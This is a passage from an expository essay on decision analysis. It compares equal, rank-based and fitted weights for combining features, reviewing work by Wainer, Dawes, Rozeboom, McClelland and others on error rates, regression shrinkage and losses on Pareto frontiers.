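(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n).

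Rank-order centroid weights follow the same reasoning as the expected utility argument for equal weights, except that the person now knows the order of the weights. As with swing weighting, that order has to refer to the scales in use.

The angle formula from the previous section shows how much the ranking helps. The table gives the share of pairs each method misranks at the three corners, again assuming that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

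| True weights | Equal weights | Centroid weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 30% | 14% |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 20% | 13% |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0% | 18% |

The error is always largest at a corner of the triangle, so if the ranking is correct, centroid weights misrank at most 18% of pairs, while equal weights can misrank up to 30%. Equal weights are better when the true weights are nearly equal.

### Simulations and real decisions

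Several researchers have tested ranking formulas by simulation. In the procedure that Barron and Barrett introduced, a computer draws a random set of "true" weights and keeps only their order. It converts that order into weights by a formula, then invents options with random features. A trial counts as a hit if the formula and the true weights choose the same option. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas and found centroid weights the most accurate. The other two were older:

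- **Rank-sum weights** fall in equal steps. For three features they are proportional to 3, 2 and 1, which gives .50, .33 and .17.
- **Rank-reciprocal weights** are proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives .55, .27 and .18.

Danielson and Ekenberg found that which weighting method does best depends on how the computer draws the true weights. When it drew evenly from all sets of weights that add up to one, centroid weights found the best option in 79–90% of trials, depending on the number of features and options. When it drew each weight separately between 0 and 100 and then divided by the total, they found it in 73–87%. With 12 features and 12 options, switching from the first way of drawing weights to the second was alone enough to lower the rate from 83% to 73%.

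The result again depends on how the weights are normalised. If the computer draws evenly from weights that add up to one, their average is the centroid by definition. If it instead draws three numbers between 0 and 100, the highest averages 75, the middle one 50 and the lowest 25. Those averages are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, the same as rank-sum weights. Danielson and Ekenberg report that rank-sum weights do best under this second procedure, as Roberts and Goodwin had found in 2002. Neither way of drawing weights is obviously closer to how people's values vary.

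Comparing the formulas with weights that people actually gave avoids having to choose a distribution. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight methods against a large sample of such weights. The sum-reciprocal method, which combines the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal formulas, came closest on average. It gives weights of .52, .30 and .17 for three features. Another method, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it, did equally well on three of the four measures. Rank-sum weights generally came next. All three methods give the first of three features less weight than the centroid does. However, people's stated weights may be too close to equal, since people tend to adjust them too little for differences in range.

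Stillwell and Edwards compared equal weights with ranking formulas in three practical problems, judging both against the weights that people had given. They report how well each method reproduced the order of the options, and we can convert their figures into the approximate share of pairs of options that each method put in the wrong order.

| Problem | Equal | Rank-sum | Rank-reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
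| Los Angeles school plans, 1978–79 | 15% | 1% | 4% |
| Los Angeles school plans, 1981–82 | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| Nuclear waste sites | 13% | 7% | 33% |
| Cars from 1978 | 21% | 18% | 11% |

Rank-sum weights were better than equal weights throughout, but rank-reciprocal weights put a third of the pairs of waste sites in the wrong order, far more than equal weights did. Stillwell and Edwards's conclusion that ranking was better throughout is therefore too broad. The rank-reciprocal formula gave the top feature a weight of .386, while the specialists gave it .267. So a correct ranking can give worse results than equal weights if the formula makes the weights too steep. In Los Angeles, all the methods chose the same best plan, so the errors would have mattered only if the district had needed the order of the other plans.

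### When to ask for more than a ranking

People make mistakes when they give numerical weights, and these mistakes could cancel the benefit of asking for numbers. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) simulated this by adding random error to judgments about the ratios between weights. Numerical weights led to better decisions than rankings when the error was small or moderate, and equally good ones when it was large. Equal weights were substantially worse than both in every case. The paper concludes that numerical weights are usually worth the extra effort, and that a ranking is a good substitute when they are not.

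People can also give more information than a ranking without giving a full set of numbers. Danielson and Ekenberg simulated people who rank the features and say whether each is slightly, clearly or much more important than the next. The best formula for turning these answers into weights found the right option in 87% of trials on average, compared with 81% for centroid weights. Stillwell and Edwards tested a method that needs only the ranking and the weight of the top feature, and uses whichever simple formula gives a top weight closest to that one. In Los Angeles, it reproduced the plans' overall scores with a correlation of .996, so they called the effort of eliciting over 150 weights unnecessary. But they took the top weight from the full set that people had already given, and left it to later work to test whether people can supply that weight on its own.

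The value of learning the weights depends on how it could change the choice. In the first example of this section, someone who doesn't know the weights chooses A and expects a utility of 14. Someone who learns the weights first chooses B if true utility is 3x + y, getting 14, and otherwise chooses A, getting 17. The average is 15.5, so the information is worth 1.5 units of utility, and asking for it is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than that. If one option dominated the other, the information would be worth nothing.

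An analyst can often find out how precise the answer needs to be before asking anyone. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, offers theorems for working this out in a given problem, but simple cases need only arithmetic. Stillwell and Edwards imagine a buyer whose true weights on four features of a car are .4, .4, .1 and .1. Two of the cars have these scores:

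| Car | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Equal weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 | 77.25 | 65.1 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 | 66.25 | 78.7 |

With equal weights, the analyst chooses car 2, which gives the buyer 17.3% less utility than car 3 would have. Suppose the analyst knows that the first two features have the same weight as each other, and so do the last two. Car 3 scores a total of 60 points more than car 2 on the first pair and 104 fewer on the second, so it is the better car if the weight on each of the first two features is more than 1.73 times (104 ÷ 60) the weight on each of the last two. The buyer only has to say whether the ratio is above or below 1.73, rather than give four exact weights. This buyer's ratio is 4, so a rough answer would be enough.

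## How closely an unweighted sum follows a weighted one

The error rates in the last two sections are based on the assumption that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. This is rarely true of real features. For example, applicants with high test scores tend to have good grades too. When features rise and fall together, their weights matter less. Psychologists and statisticians have studied this effect using the correlation between the weighted and unweighted sums. A correlation of 1 means that both sums rank all options in the same order.

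### The correlation between the two sums

Suppose there are k standardised features and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ. True utility is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights have a positive mean m and a coefficient of variation CV. We can write A for 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which adds up one feature's correlations with all k features, including itself. Then:

- The unweighted sum has a variance of kA.
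- The weighted sum has a variance of km²[A + CV²(1 − ρ)].
- The covariance of the two sums is kmA.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels m and gives the correlation r:

r = 1/√(1 + CV² × (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + kρ)).

When ρ is zero, this is the cosine formula from the section on wrong weights. For the true weights (3, 1), where CV is 0.5, the correlation depends on ρ as follows.

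| Correlation between the features | Correlation between the sums | Share of pairs misranked |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .96 | 9% |
| 0 | .89 | 15% |
| −.5 | .76 | 23% |

The last column assumes that the features are normally distributed, so the share is again θ/180°, where r is the cosine of θ.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, explains the effect by splitting each feature into the option's average over all the features and the feature's deviation from that average. The unweighted sum depends only on the average. Unequal weights change the ranking only through the deviations, which get smaller as the features become more alike. The quantity involved, (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + kρ), is one minus coefficient alpha, an established psychometric measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another. A high alpha therefore means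 that a test score is insensitive to the weights on its items.

### Many features that move together

In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved the result that started this literature. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, summarizes it by saying that with enough positively correlated predictors, virtually any weighted sum of them gives the same prediction. This is because, when ρ is positive, the term kρ in the formula grows with the number of features, so the fraction that multiplies CV² shrinks towards zero. The next table gives the correlation between the two sums when CV is 1, which means the weights are very unequal.

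| Number of features | ρ = 0 | ρ = .2 | ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .71 | .80 | .89 |
| 10 | .71 | .88 | .96 |
| 30 | .71 | .95 | .98 |

Adding features doesn't bring the unweighted sum closer to the weighted one if the features are uncorrelated. If the correlation between features is even .2, thirty of them are enough to bring the two sums close together.

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that weights are irrelevant to anyone who picks from the top of a list, because the rank order stays almost constant. But with normally distributed features, two sums that correlate at .99 still rank about 4.5% of pairs in opposite orders, and two that correlate at .95 do so for about 10%. Two close candidates for a job may well be one of those pairs.

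The theorem also needs the weights to stay reasonably even as features are added, since a growing CV can cancel the benefit of a growing k. The extreme case is a true utility that depends on one feature only. CV² is then k − 1, the largest value it can have without negative weights, and the formula reduces to

r² = [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published this minimum in 1975, and *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* uses it to argue against equal weights. The minimum correlation is .71 for two uncorrelated features and .32 for ten. If the ten features correlate .5 with each other, it rises to .74. The minimum still falls as features are added, approaching the square root of ρ, the correlation between features. Adding features raises the correlation between the two sums when the weights are fairly even and lowers it when one feature has all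 the weight.

Most real cases lie between these. Rozeboom points out that if weights are spread evenly over a range with no negative values, CV² is at most about a third, which keeps the correlation above .86 even for uncorrelated features. A few large weights among many small ones lower the correlation more. If one feature out of ten has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 1, CV² is 2.0, and the correlation is .58 for uncorrelated features and .92 for features that correlate at .5.

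### Groups of features

Pairs of features seldom all have the same correlation. Suppose an employer uses eight tests, four verbal and four mathematical. Tests of the same kind correlate .7, and tests of different kinds correlate .1. Half of the true weights are 3 and half are 1, so their CV is 0.5. The average correlation between tests is .36, and with that value the formula gives a correlation of .98 between the two sums.

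How closely the unweighted sum follows the weighted one depends on which tests have the large weights. If the verbal and mathematical groups each have two tests with a weight of 3 and two with a weight of 1, the correlation is .99 and the unweighted sum misranks 5% of pairs. If all the verbal tests have a weight of 3 and all the mathematical tests a weight of 1, the correlation is .92 and it misranks 13%. Tests within a group are nearly interchangeable, so errors in their weights offset each other. Verbal and mathematical ability are separate in this example, so no other test offsets an error in how much one counts relative to the other.

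Rozeboom analyzes the general case with principal components, which are the independent directions in which the features vary, ordered from most variance to least. The formula with coefficient alpha roughly predicts the result for weights whose pattern is unrelated to the groups. For the worst case, Rozeboom replaces one minus alpha with the variance of the second component divided by that of the first. In the example, this raises the value from .18 to .77. A high alpha therefore doesn't guarantee that an unweighted sum will closely follow a weighted one. An analyst who suspects that people care more about one group of features than another should weight the groups, even if the weights within each group can safely be equal.

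A high correlation is also weak evidence that the trade-off rates are right. With two uncorrelated features, an unweighted sum correlates .95 with a true utility whose weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, whichever feature has the larger weight. If the features correlate .5, the sum still correlates .95 when the ratio is about 3.6 to 1. With three or more features, every set of weights other than the best-fitting one belongs to an infinite class of sets that fit equally well, as Waller points out in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*. A proxy that correlates well with true utility in existing data may therefore have the trade-off rate between two features wrong by a factor of three.

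### Wainer's theorem and its errors

The most quoted defence of equal weights is Wainer's paper subtitled *It Don't Make No Nevermind*. Wainer considers predicting an outcome with a variance of 1, such as first-year grades, that depends partly on k uncorrelated standardised features and partly on chance. Wainer assumes that the best weight for each feature is equally likely to be anywhere from .25 to .75, and asks how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using .5 for all of them.

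If a weight is wrong by γ, the share of the outcome's variance that the forecast explains falls by γ². Wainer integrates γ² over the possible errors, from −.25 to .25, and gets 1/96. Wainer's theorem is therefore that the expected loss for k features is below k/96 of the variance, or about 2% for two features.

That figure is half what it should be. The integral of γ² is 1/96, but the average is that integral divided by the width of the interval, which is .5. The expected loss is therefore 1/48 per feature and k/48 in total. Wainer makes the same mistake in an example earlier in the paper, in which a weight may fall anywhere between .8 and 1 and the best value is .9. The expected loss there should be .0033, not .00067.

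Correlation between the features doesn't change the expected loss as the theorem defines it, so Wainer is also wrong to add that the loss is obviously smaller if the features are correlated. Correlation adds a term γᵢγⱼρᵢⱼ to the loss for each ordered pair of different features i and j, but if the errors are independent and average zero, each of these terms also averages zero, and the expected loss is still k/48.

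Wainer's remark holds for rankings. If the best weights are all .6, a forecaster who uses .5 will predict outcomes that are too close to average but will still put everyone in the right order. Only differences among the best weights can cause misrankings. If every pair of features has the correlation ρ, these differences contribute (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/48 to the expected loss, which falls as ρ rises. For two uncorrelated features, this contribution is 1/48, which by coincidence equals Wainer's k/96.

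Rozeboom also found that Wainer's assumptions can hold for at most three uncorrelated features. When features are uncorrelated, the variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which cannot exceed the outcome's total variance of 1. Weights that average .5 contribute at least .25 each on average. Wainer says that the result applies to any interval of the same width, and lower weights do leave room for more features. But each feature then explains less variance, so the same loss is a larger share of the total. With weights between .25 and .75, the features explain 13/48 each on average, and a loss of 1/48 each is a thirteenth of the total. With weights between 0 and .5, they explain 4/48 each on average, and the same loss is a quarter of the total. Wainer calls the loss "very modest", but few people would describe a loss of a quarter that way.

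In 1978, the journal that had printed the theorem published a comment by James Laughlin, which Rozeboom credits with correcting it. In *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979), Laughlin notes that Wainer, too, tempered his view in a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Regression and Regressors* (1978). Rozeboom thought the theorem's relevance to practical prediction was "almost nil", but defended a milder claim that when many features correlate at least modestly and their weights are already roughly right, rounding the weights to small whole numbers has almost no effect. In Rozeboom's words, "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort." This supports rounding weights of 3.2 and 0.9 to 3 and 1, but not replacing both with 1.

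### Why fitted weights can do worse on new cases

The comparison so far has been with the true weights, but forecasters have to estimate theirs, usually by regression on a sample of past cases. Regression fits some of the chance variation in that sample, so the fitted weights predict new cases less well than the old ones, a drop statisticians call shrinkage. Wainer observes that equal weights cannot fit the noise in a sample, because they are not estimated from it, and that a few outliers cannot distort them.

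Equal weights introduce a bias that stays the same however much data there is. Fitted weights are right on average but vary from sample to sample, though this estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. To estimate roughly when each error is larger, let R² be the share of the outcome's variance that the true weights explain, r the correlation between the true-weighted and unweighted sums, and n the number of cases.

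- Equal weights explain R²(1 − r²) less of the variance than the true weights do.
- Fitted weights explain about (k − 1)(1 − R²)/n less.

The second expression has k − 1 instead of k because an error that raises or lowers all the weights in proportion leaves the ranking alone. It is accurate only for samples much larger than k. Setting the two losses equal gives the sample size at which regression starts to do better:

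n = (k − 1)(1 − R²)/[R²(1 − r²)].

The next table applies this to four features with true weights in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1.

| Share of variance the true weights explain | Cases needed if ρ = 0 | Cases needed if ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 102 | 442 |
| 30% | 42 | 182 |
| 50% | 18 | 78 |

Correlated features favour equal weights because correlation reduces the bias from using equal weights without reducing the error from estimating the weights by regression. Noisy outcomes also favour equal weights because noise makes the true weights hard to estimate. For uncorrelated features, equal weights do better than regression if the true weights, plotted as a point, are less than √[(k − 1)(1 − R²)/n] from the line on which all weights are equal. This distance shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows.

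Dawes cites simulations from the early 1970s for the rule of thumb that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For four features that is 60 to 80 cases, well within the table's range. Dawes adds that the exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the features are correlated. Judging by the table, these two factors can change the number more than tenfold.

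Wainer disagreed with Einhorn and Hogarth about this trade-off. Einhorn and Hogarth recommended equal weights except when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer recommended them even then, because of the theorem. Einhorn and Hogarth had the stronger argument, since the theorem understates the bias.

Equal weights also avoid estimation error only if someone already knows which features to include and the sign of each. Wainer suggests running a regression to decide, dropping features with small weights and reversing those with large negative ones, but this reintroduces estimation error. In the table's uncorrelated case where the true weights explain 30% of the variance, the smallest of the four weights has about a 22% chance of coming out negative in a regression on 42 cases. Getting that one sign wrong reduces the variance that equal weights explain from 25% to 16%. Much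 of the good performance of equal weights comes from prior knowledge of the signs.

### Dawes's five comparisons

An empirical result drew attention to unweighted sums. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several ways of combining the same information. According to Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, the *Psychological Review* rejected their paper as "premature", and distinguished members of a conference audience told Dawes the results were impossible. Some listeners tried the method on their own data and found it worked.

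Dawes's 1979 paper presents the comparisons again. Each number below is a correlation with the actual outcome.

| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
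| Faculty ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. In the next two, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, including test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. The fourth task was to predict how faculty members would rate 111 graduate students at Oregon some years after admission, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their college. The judges were the admissions committee, but Dawes could compare their ratings for only 23 of the students. The last task is the ellipse experiment described earlier.

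Equal weights beat the average judge every time and beat nearly all the individual judges. Only five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none of the Illinois or Oregon students did.

The five rows provide only three useful comparisons with regression. Both rows on grades use the same 90 students, so their formulas have identical results, and the ellipses had no random error for regression to fit. Equal weights did better in two of the three comparisons, those on grades and faculty ratings. The one on grades had nine students per feature, well short of Dawes's 15 or 20. For faculty ratings, Dawes fitted the weights to half of the sample, or about 18 students per feature. Testing them on the remaining 55 or so students gives a correlation with a standard error of more than .1, so chance may explain why regression's .38 is below the .48 for equal weights.

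For the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 cases per feature, regression explained 21% of the variance in diagnoses and equal weights explained about 12%. Dawes says that the problem of finding the best weights has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones do almost as well. Equal weights were evidently not near the best ones in this case. Rozeboom shows that the accuracy of an equal-weight sum is the accuracy of the best-fitting sum times the correlation between the two sums. The accuracies here were .34 for equal weights and .46 for regression, so the correlation is .74. For normally distributed scores, this means that the two formulas would rank nearly a quarter of all pairs of patients differently. The corresponding correlations are .87 for grades and .89 for faculty ratings.

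Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in every row of the table, but this does not strengthen the case that weights are unimportant. Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task from a bell curve, ignoring minus signs so that every feature kept its correct direction. If the features are uncorrelated, such weights average 87% of the accuracy of equal weights with three features and 82% with ten or eleven, whatever the true weights are. In the table they average between 81% and 88%. The results would therefore have looked much the same if the true weights had been very unequal. They do confirm that the signs were right and that judges are inconsistent.

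Dawes gives another example of why choosing the right features matters. Researchers asked one partner in each of 42 couples to record how often the couple made love and how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, and only two of the 30 happy ones did. When Dawes and a colleague repeated the study with 27 people, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with ratings of happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. Dawes tried no other weights, so we don't know how much better the best weights would have predicted happiness than simple subtraction did.

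### Later tests, and a compromise

In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer, Daniel Goldstein and others ran a larger comparison, testing simple rules on 20 data sets. The task was to say which of two things had more of some quantity. The researchers first reduced every feature to two values, such as high and low. Equal weights then chose correctly in 69% of new cases and regression in 68%, as Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) report in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*. When the researchers used the exact values, regression rose to 76%. They gave no matching figure for equal weights, so the near tie may not hold when regression has all the information.

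Hogarth and Karelaia also showed mathematically that regression tends to beat equal weights when some features predict the outcome much better than others and when there are many cases per feature. This agrees with the break-even formula above.

Forecasters do not have to choose one or the other. Laughlin's alternative starts from a prior belief that the weights are equal and lets the data revise it. With uncorrelated features, this amounts to moving each fitted weight part of the way towards a common value. The smaller the sample, the further the weights move. The right distance depends on how much the true weights differ compared with the error in estimating them:

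share of the distance to move = estimation variance/(estimation variance + variance of the true weights).

In the earlier example, four uncorrelated features explain 30% of the variance. With 42 cases, equal weights and fitted weights each lose about 5 of those 30 percentage points. Moving the fitted weights halfway to their average loses only about 2.5. This halves both the bias of equal weights and the random errors in the fitted ones, and because the losses depend on squared errors, each falls to a quarter, or about 1.25 points. A forecaster won't know how much the true weights differ, but can estimate it from how much more the fitted weights vary than sampling error alone would produce. If they vary no more than that, equal weights are the best estimate.

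Laughlin compared this method with ridge regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero instead of towards each other. When the pull is very strong, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's correlation with the outcome, so the weights are equal only if every feature predicts the outcome equally well.

The argument from estimation error depends on noise, so it has limited use outside forecasting. If true utility is exactly a weighted sum and a person can state the utility of an option without error, k suitably varied options are enough to solve for all k weights. Equal weights then have no estimation error to avoid, and their only advantages are the effort they save and whatever correlation the features provide. People do make errors when they state their values, but in the simulations in the previous section, even large errors did not make equal weights the better choice.

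## When choosing the best option makes the weights matter

The correlations in the last section measure how closely two sums agree over a whole set of options. Someone choosing a single option needs only the top of the ranking to be right, and a proxy can rank most options correctly but still put the wrong one first. In Stillwell and Edwards's car-buying example, equal-weight scores correlated .90 with true utility among the four cars that no other car dominated, but the buyer lost 17.3% of the attainable utility by using equal weights.

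Across the buyer's original eight cars, every pair of features was positively correlated. Among the four left after removing the dominated cars, the second feature correlated −.89 with the third and −.62 with the fourth, so a buyer who wanted more of one feature had to accept less of another.

### Negative correlations on the frontier

McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* turns this observation into a general argument against equal weights. Regression is used to predict the outcome for every option, but a decision maker wants only the best one and can ignore any option that another dominates, which leaves the Pareto frontier. With two features, of any two options on the frontier, the one with more of the first feature must have less of the second, or it would dominate the other option. The rank correlation between the features is therefore exactly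 −1 on the frontier, whatever it is over all options.

In graduate admissions, applicants with higher test scores tend to have higher grades, but a committee doesn't need a formula to prefer someone with a GRE score of 700 and a GPA of 3.8 to someone with 400 and 2.5. The applicants who are hard to judge are strong on one measure and weak on the other. In other decisions, the features conflict across all the options, as when the faster ways of getting to work cost more.

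The ordinary correlation between the two features on the frontier depends on the frontier's shape. McClelland uses the curves xᵃ + yᵃ = 1, which give a straight line when a is 1, a quarter circle when a is 2, and nearly a square corner when a is 8. He argues that a lies between 1 and 8 in most real problems with two features. Above 8, some option is nearly perfect on both features, so the choice is easy. Below 1, the best option always has the most of one feature and none of the other. Between these limits, the correlation ranges from −1 to −.73.

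Such correlations greatly weaken the agreement between the unweighted sum and true utility. With true weights of 3 and 1, the correlation between the sum and utility falls from .89 when the features are uncorrelated to .35 on the quarter circle, where the features correlate at −.93.

With more features, an option can gain on one by giving up a little of several others, so each pair of features conflicts less. The average correlation among k features cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), and McClelland's simulated frontiers came close to that limit whatever their shape. In one of his real cases, a Massachusetts school board had to divide a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. Over the six plans it considered, the correlations averaged −.33, the lowest possible average for four features. Adding up the four amounts could not help the board choose, because every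 plan added up to the whole budget.

David Seaver found the same effect in an unpublished simulation from 1973, which Stillwell and Edwards describe. The simulation used 1,000 options with five features, whose true weights were 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Equal-weight scores correlated .75 with true utility over all the options but only .51 over the 100 that no other option dominated. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right order but much too even, correlated .97 over all the options and .96 over those 100.

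### What the wrong choice costs

We can't tell from a low correlation on the frontier how much utility the chooser loses. Two frontiers for the running example, with true utility 3x + y, show how much the loss can vary.

Suppose first that the options lie on the line x + y = 10, with neither feature below zero. The unweighted sum is 10 for every option, so the proxy ranks them all equally. True utility runs from 10 at (0, 10) to 30 at (10, 0), and a point picked at random on the line has an expected true utility of 20. If the line tilts slightly to run from (10, 0) to (0, 10.1), the proxy ranks (0, 10.1) highest, although it has the lowest true utility on the line.

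Now suppose the options lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 100. The unweighted sum is highest at (7.07, 7.07), where true utility is 28.3. True utility is highest at (9.49, 3.16), where it is 31.6. Choosing by the unweighted sum therefore gives 10.6% less true utility than choosing the best option.

This loss equals 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. On a circle, a weighted sum is highest at the point in the direction of its weights, and true utility at any other point is its maximum multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that point and the best one. Here θ is 26.6°, and its cosine is .894. Swapping the weights by mistake and maximising x + 3y would double the angle to 53.1° and lose 40%.

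The same rule holds for more features if the frontier is part of a sphere. The share of utility lost is then 1 − 1/√(1 + CV²), which can be large when there are many features. If only one of ten features matters, equal weights lose 68% of the utility.

McClelland's other curves cover the range between these cases. The next table applies them to true weights of 3 and 1 and adds the loss from using x alone.

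| Exponent a | Correlation between features | Correlation between the sums | Loss from equal weights | Loss from using x alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −.93 | .35 | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | −.86 | .48 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 8 | −.73 | .62 | 1.8% | 19.7% |

On a nearly straight frontier, with a at 1.1, choosing by equal weights loses 29%, while choosing by x alone loses almost nothing. The best option on a straight frontier is at one end, so knowing which end matters most. A strongly curved frontier has good options in the middle, and choosing by equal weights leads to them.

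McClelland concludes that a chooser seldom needs exact weights but does need to know their order. On the quarter circle, if the larger weight is really .75 out of 1, any estimate between .6 and .9 keeps at least 95% of the attainable utility. For a particular decision, he recommends listing the undominated options and the plausible sets of weights, then calculating how much utility would be lost by using one set when another is true. In the Denver bullet choice, for example, equal weights kept only 65% of the attainable utility if stopping effectiveness deserved a weight of .7 and avoiding injury .3.

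### A guarantee for the worst case

Even if we know nothing about the frontier, we can limit how bad the proxy's choice is, provided all the true weights are positive and no feature is ever negative. Let s be the smallest true weight and t the largest. An option's true utility is at least s times its unweighted sum, because lowering every weight to s cannot raise the total. Likewise, it is at most t times the unweighted sum.

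Let P be the option that the proxy chooses and B the option with the highest true utility.

1. The true utility of P is at least s times the unweighted sum of P.
2. The unweighted sum of P is at least as high as that of B, because the proxy chose P.
3. The unweighted sum of B is at least its true utility divided by t.

Together, these imply that the true utility of P is at least s/t times that of B. For 3x + y, the proxy's choice always has at least a third of the best attainable utility. This bound holds for any number of options and any correlation between the features.

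No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. If the only options are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the proxy scores them equally, and a chooser who breaks the tie the wrong way gets 10 instead of 30, which is exactly a third. If the second option is (0, 10.01), the proxy scores it higher, and the chooser gets only slightly more than a third. With more features, the same example works if one option has only the feature with the smallest weight and the other has only the feature with the largest.

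Even a rough guess at the weights improves the guarantee. To find the guaranteed share of the best utility, we divide each true weight by the proxy's weight for the same feature, then divide the smallest of these ratios by the largest. If the true utility is 3x + y, the proxy 2x + y has ratios of 1.5 and 1, so it guarantees at least two-thirds of the best utility, compared with one-third for the unweighted sum x + y.

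The guarantee fails if features can be negative. Suppose the options are (10, 0) and (−10, 21). The second has the higher proxy score, 11 to 10, but its true utility is −9, while the first option's is 30. Replacing the second option with (−100, 111) keeps its proxy score at 11 but lowers its true utility to −189, and similar replacements can lower it without limit.

Standardised features always include negative values, so the guarantee does not cover them directly. An analyst can restore it by measuring each feature from its lowest possible value. The guarantee is then for a share of the gain over a hypothetical option with the lowest possible value on every feature, which may not be very reassuring.

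### Newman's cars

*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) gives an example with real options. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars from 0 to 1 on each of 11 features, then weighted the scores, from 20 for fuel economy down to 3 for a small turning circle. Several features conflicted, since cars with good acceleration, quiet interiors and better crash protection tended to use more fuel.

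Newman compared the club's weights with equal weights and with rank-sum weights. The last column below converts his rank correlations into the approximate share of pairs that each method ordered differently from the club.

| Weights | Car chosen | Club's points for that car | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Club | Volvo 164E | 68 | – |
| Equal | BMW 530i | 59 | 12% |
| Rank-sum | Volvo 164E | 68 | 15% |

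Equal weights agreed with the club on more pairs than rank-sum weights did, but they picked the BMW, which the club placed joint eighth. If the club's weights are right, a buyer who used equal weights would lose 13% of the attainable utility. Equal weights put the BMW only one point ahead of the Volvo, 87 to 86.

The BMW had 87% of the best utility, so the loss was far smaller than the worst case. The ratio of the club's smallest weight to its largest is 3/20, so choosing with equal weights guarantees only 15% of the best utility. The loss of about 13% was close to the 14.5% that would be lost on a spherical frontier by using equal weights in place of the club's.

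Newman also split the cars into three price groups, and equal weights and rank-sum weights each went wrong in one group. Below $5,000, equal weights chose the club's favourite, the Datsun 610, with 58 points, while rank-sum weights chose the AMC Matador, with 53. Between $5,000 and $6,000, both chose a car that shared the club's top score. Above $6,000, equal weights again chose the BMW over the Volvo. McClelland cites the Volvo as evidence that ranking the features is enough, but the results across the price groups are less one-sided.

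### The case for the full correlation

Dawes defended correlations against critics who thought they were the wrong way to judge a formula for making decisions. He argued that a graduate school with more candidates than places needs a good ranking to choose the best applicants, and that a correlation coefficient reflects ranks well.

This is a good answer when someone chooses many options at once. Under McClelland's argument, a chooser can ignore dominated options only when filling a single place. The best applicant may dominate the second-best, but a school with 20 places should still admit both. The more places there are, the less the school's decision depends on the frontier.

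If the features are normally distributed, Dawes's position is stronger than he argued, even for a single choice. True utility is then the sum of two parts, one proportional to the proxy and one independent of it. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score doesn't change the independent part on average. The expected gain over an average option is therefore r times what the true weights would have given, where r is the correlation between the proxy and true utility over all options. This ratio is the same whether there are ten options or a million.

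For 3x + y and uncorrelated features with equal standard deviations, r is .894, so the proxy loses 10.6% of the gain. This matches the loss on the quarter circle because equally common combinations of such features form circles around the average, so the best options in a large set lie roughly along an arc. If the features correlate .5, the loss is only 4%. The correlation of .35 on the frontier makes the proxy look much worse than it is. McClelland says such a correlation is not an adequate measure for a choice, and he gives it mainly to answer earlier writers in their own terms.

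So how much worse a choice equal weights produce depends largely on where the options come from. Applicants don't have to give up a fixed amount in grades for each gain in test scores, and a normal distribution may describe the pool well. A fixed budget does force a trade-off at a constant rate, which makes the frontier straight, and equal weights may then pick a very bad option. Products fall somewhere in between. A manufacturer that has to keep to a price may give up one feature for another, but not every product on sale is on the frontier. *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* (Fasolo, McClelland and Todd, 2005) cites earlier research that compared prices with *Consumer Reports* ratings and found that in some product categories the more expensive products were worse.

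Fasolo and colleagues also report that in studies of important decisions, such as choosing a home, people tended to give a few features large weights and the rest small ones. Weights like these have a high CV, which increases the loss from equal weighting whether the options form a normal cloud or a frontier.

### Selecting extreme scorers

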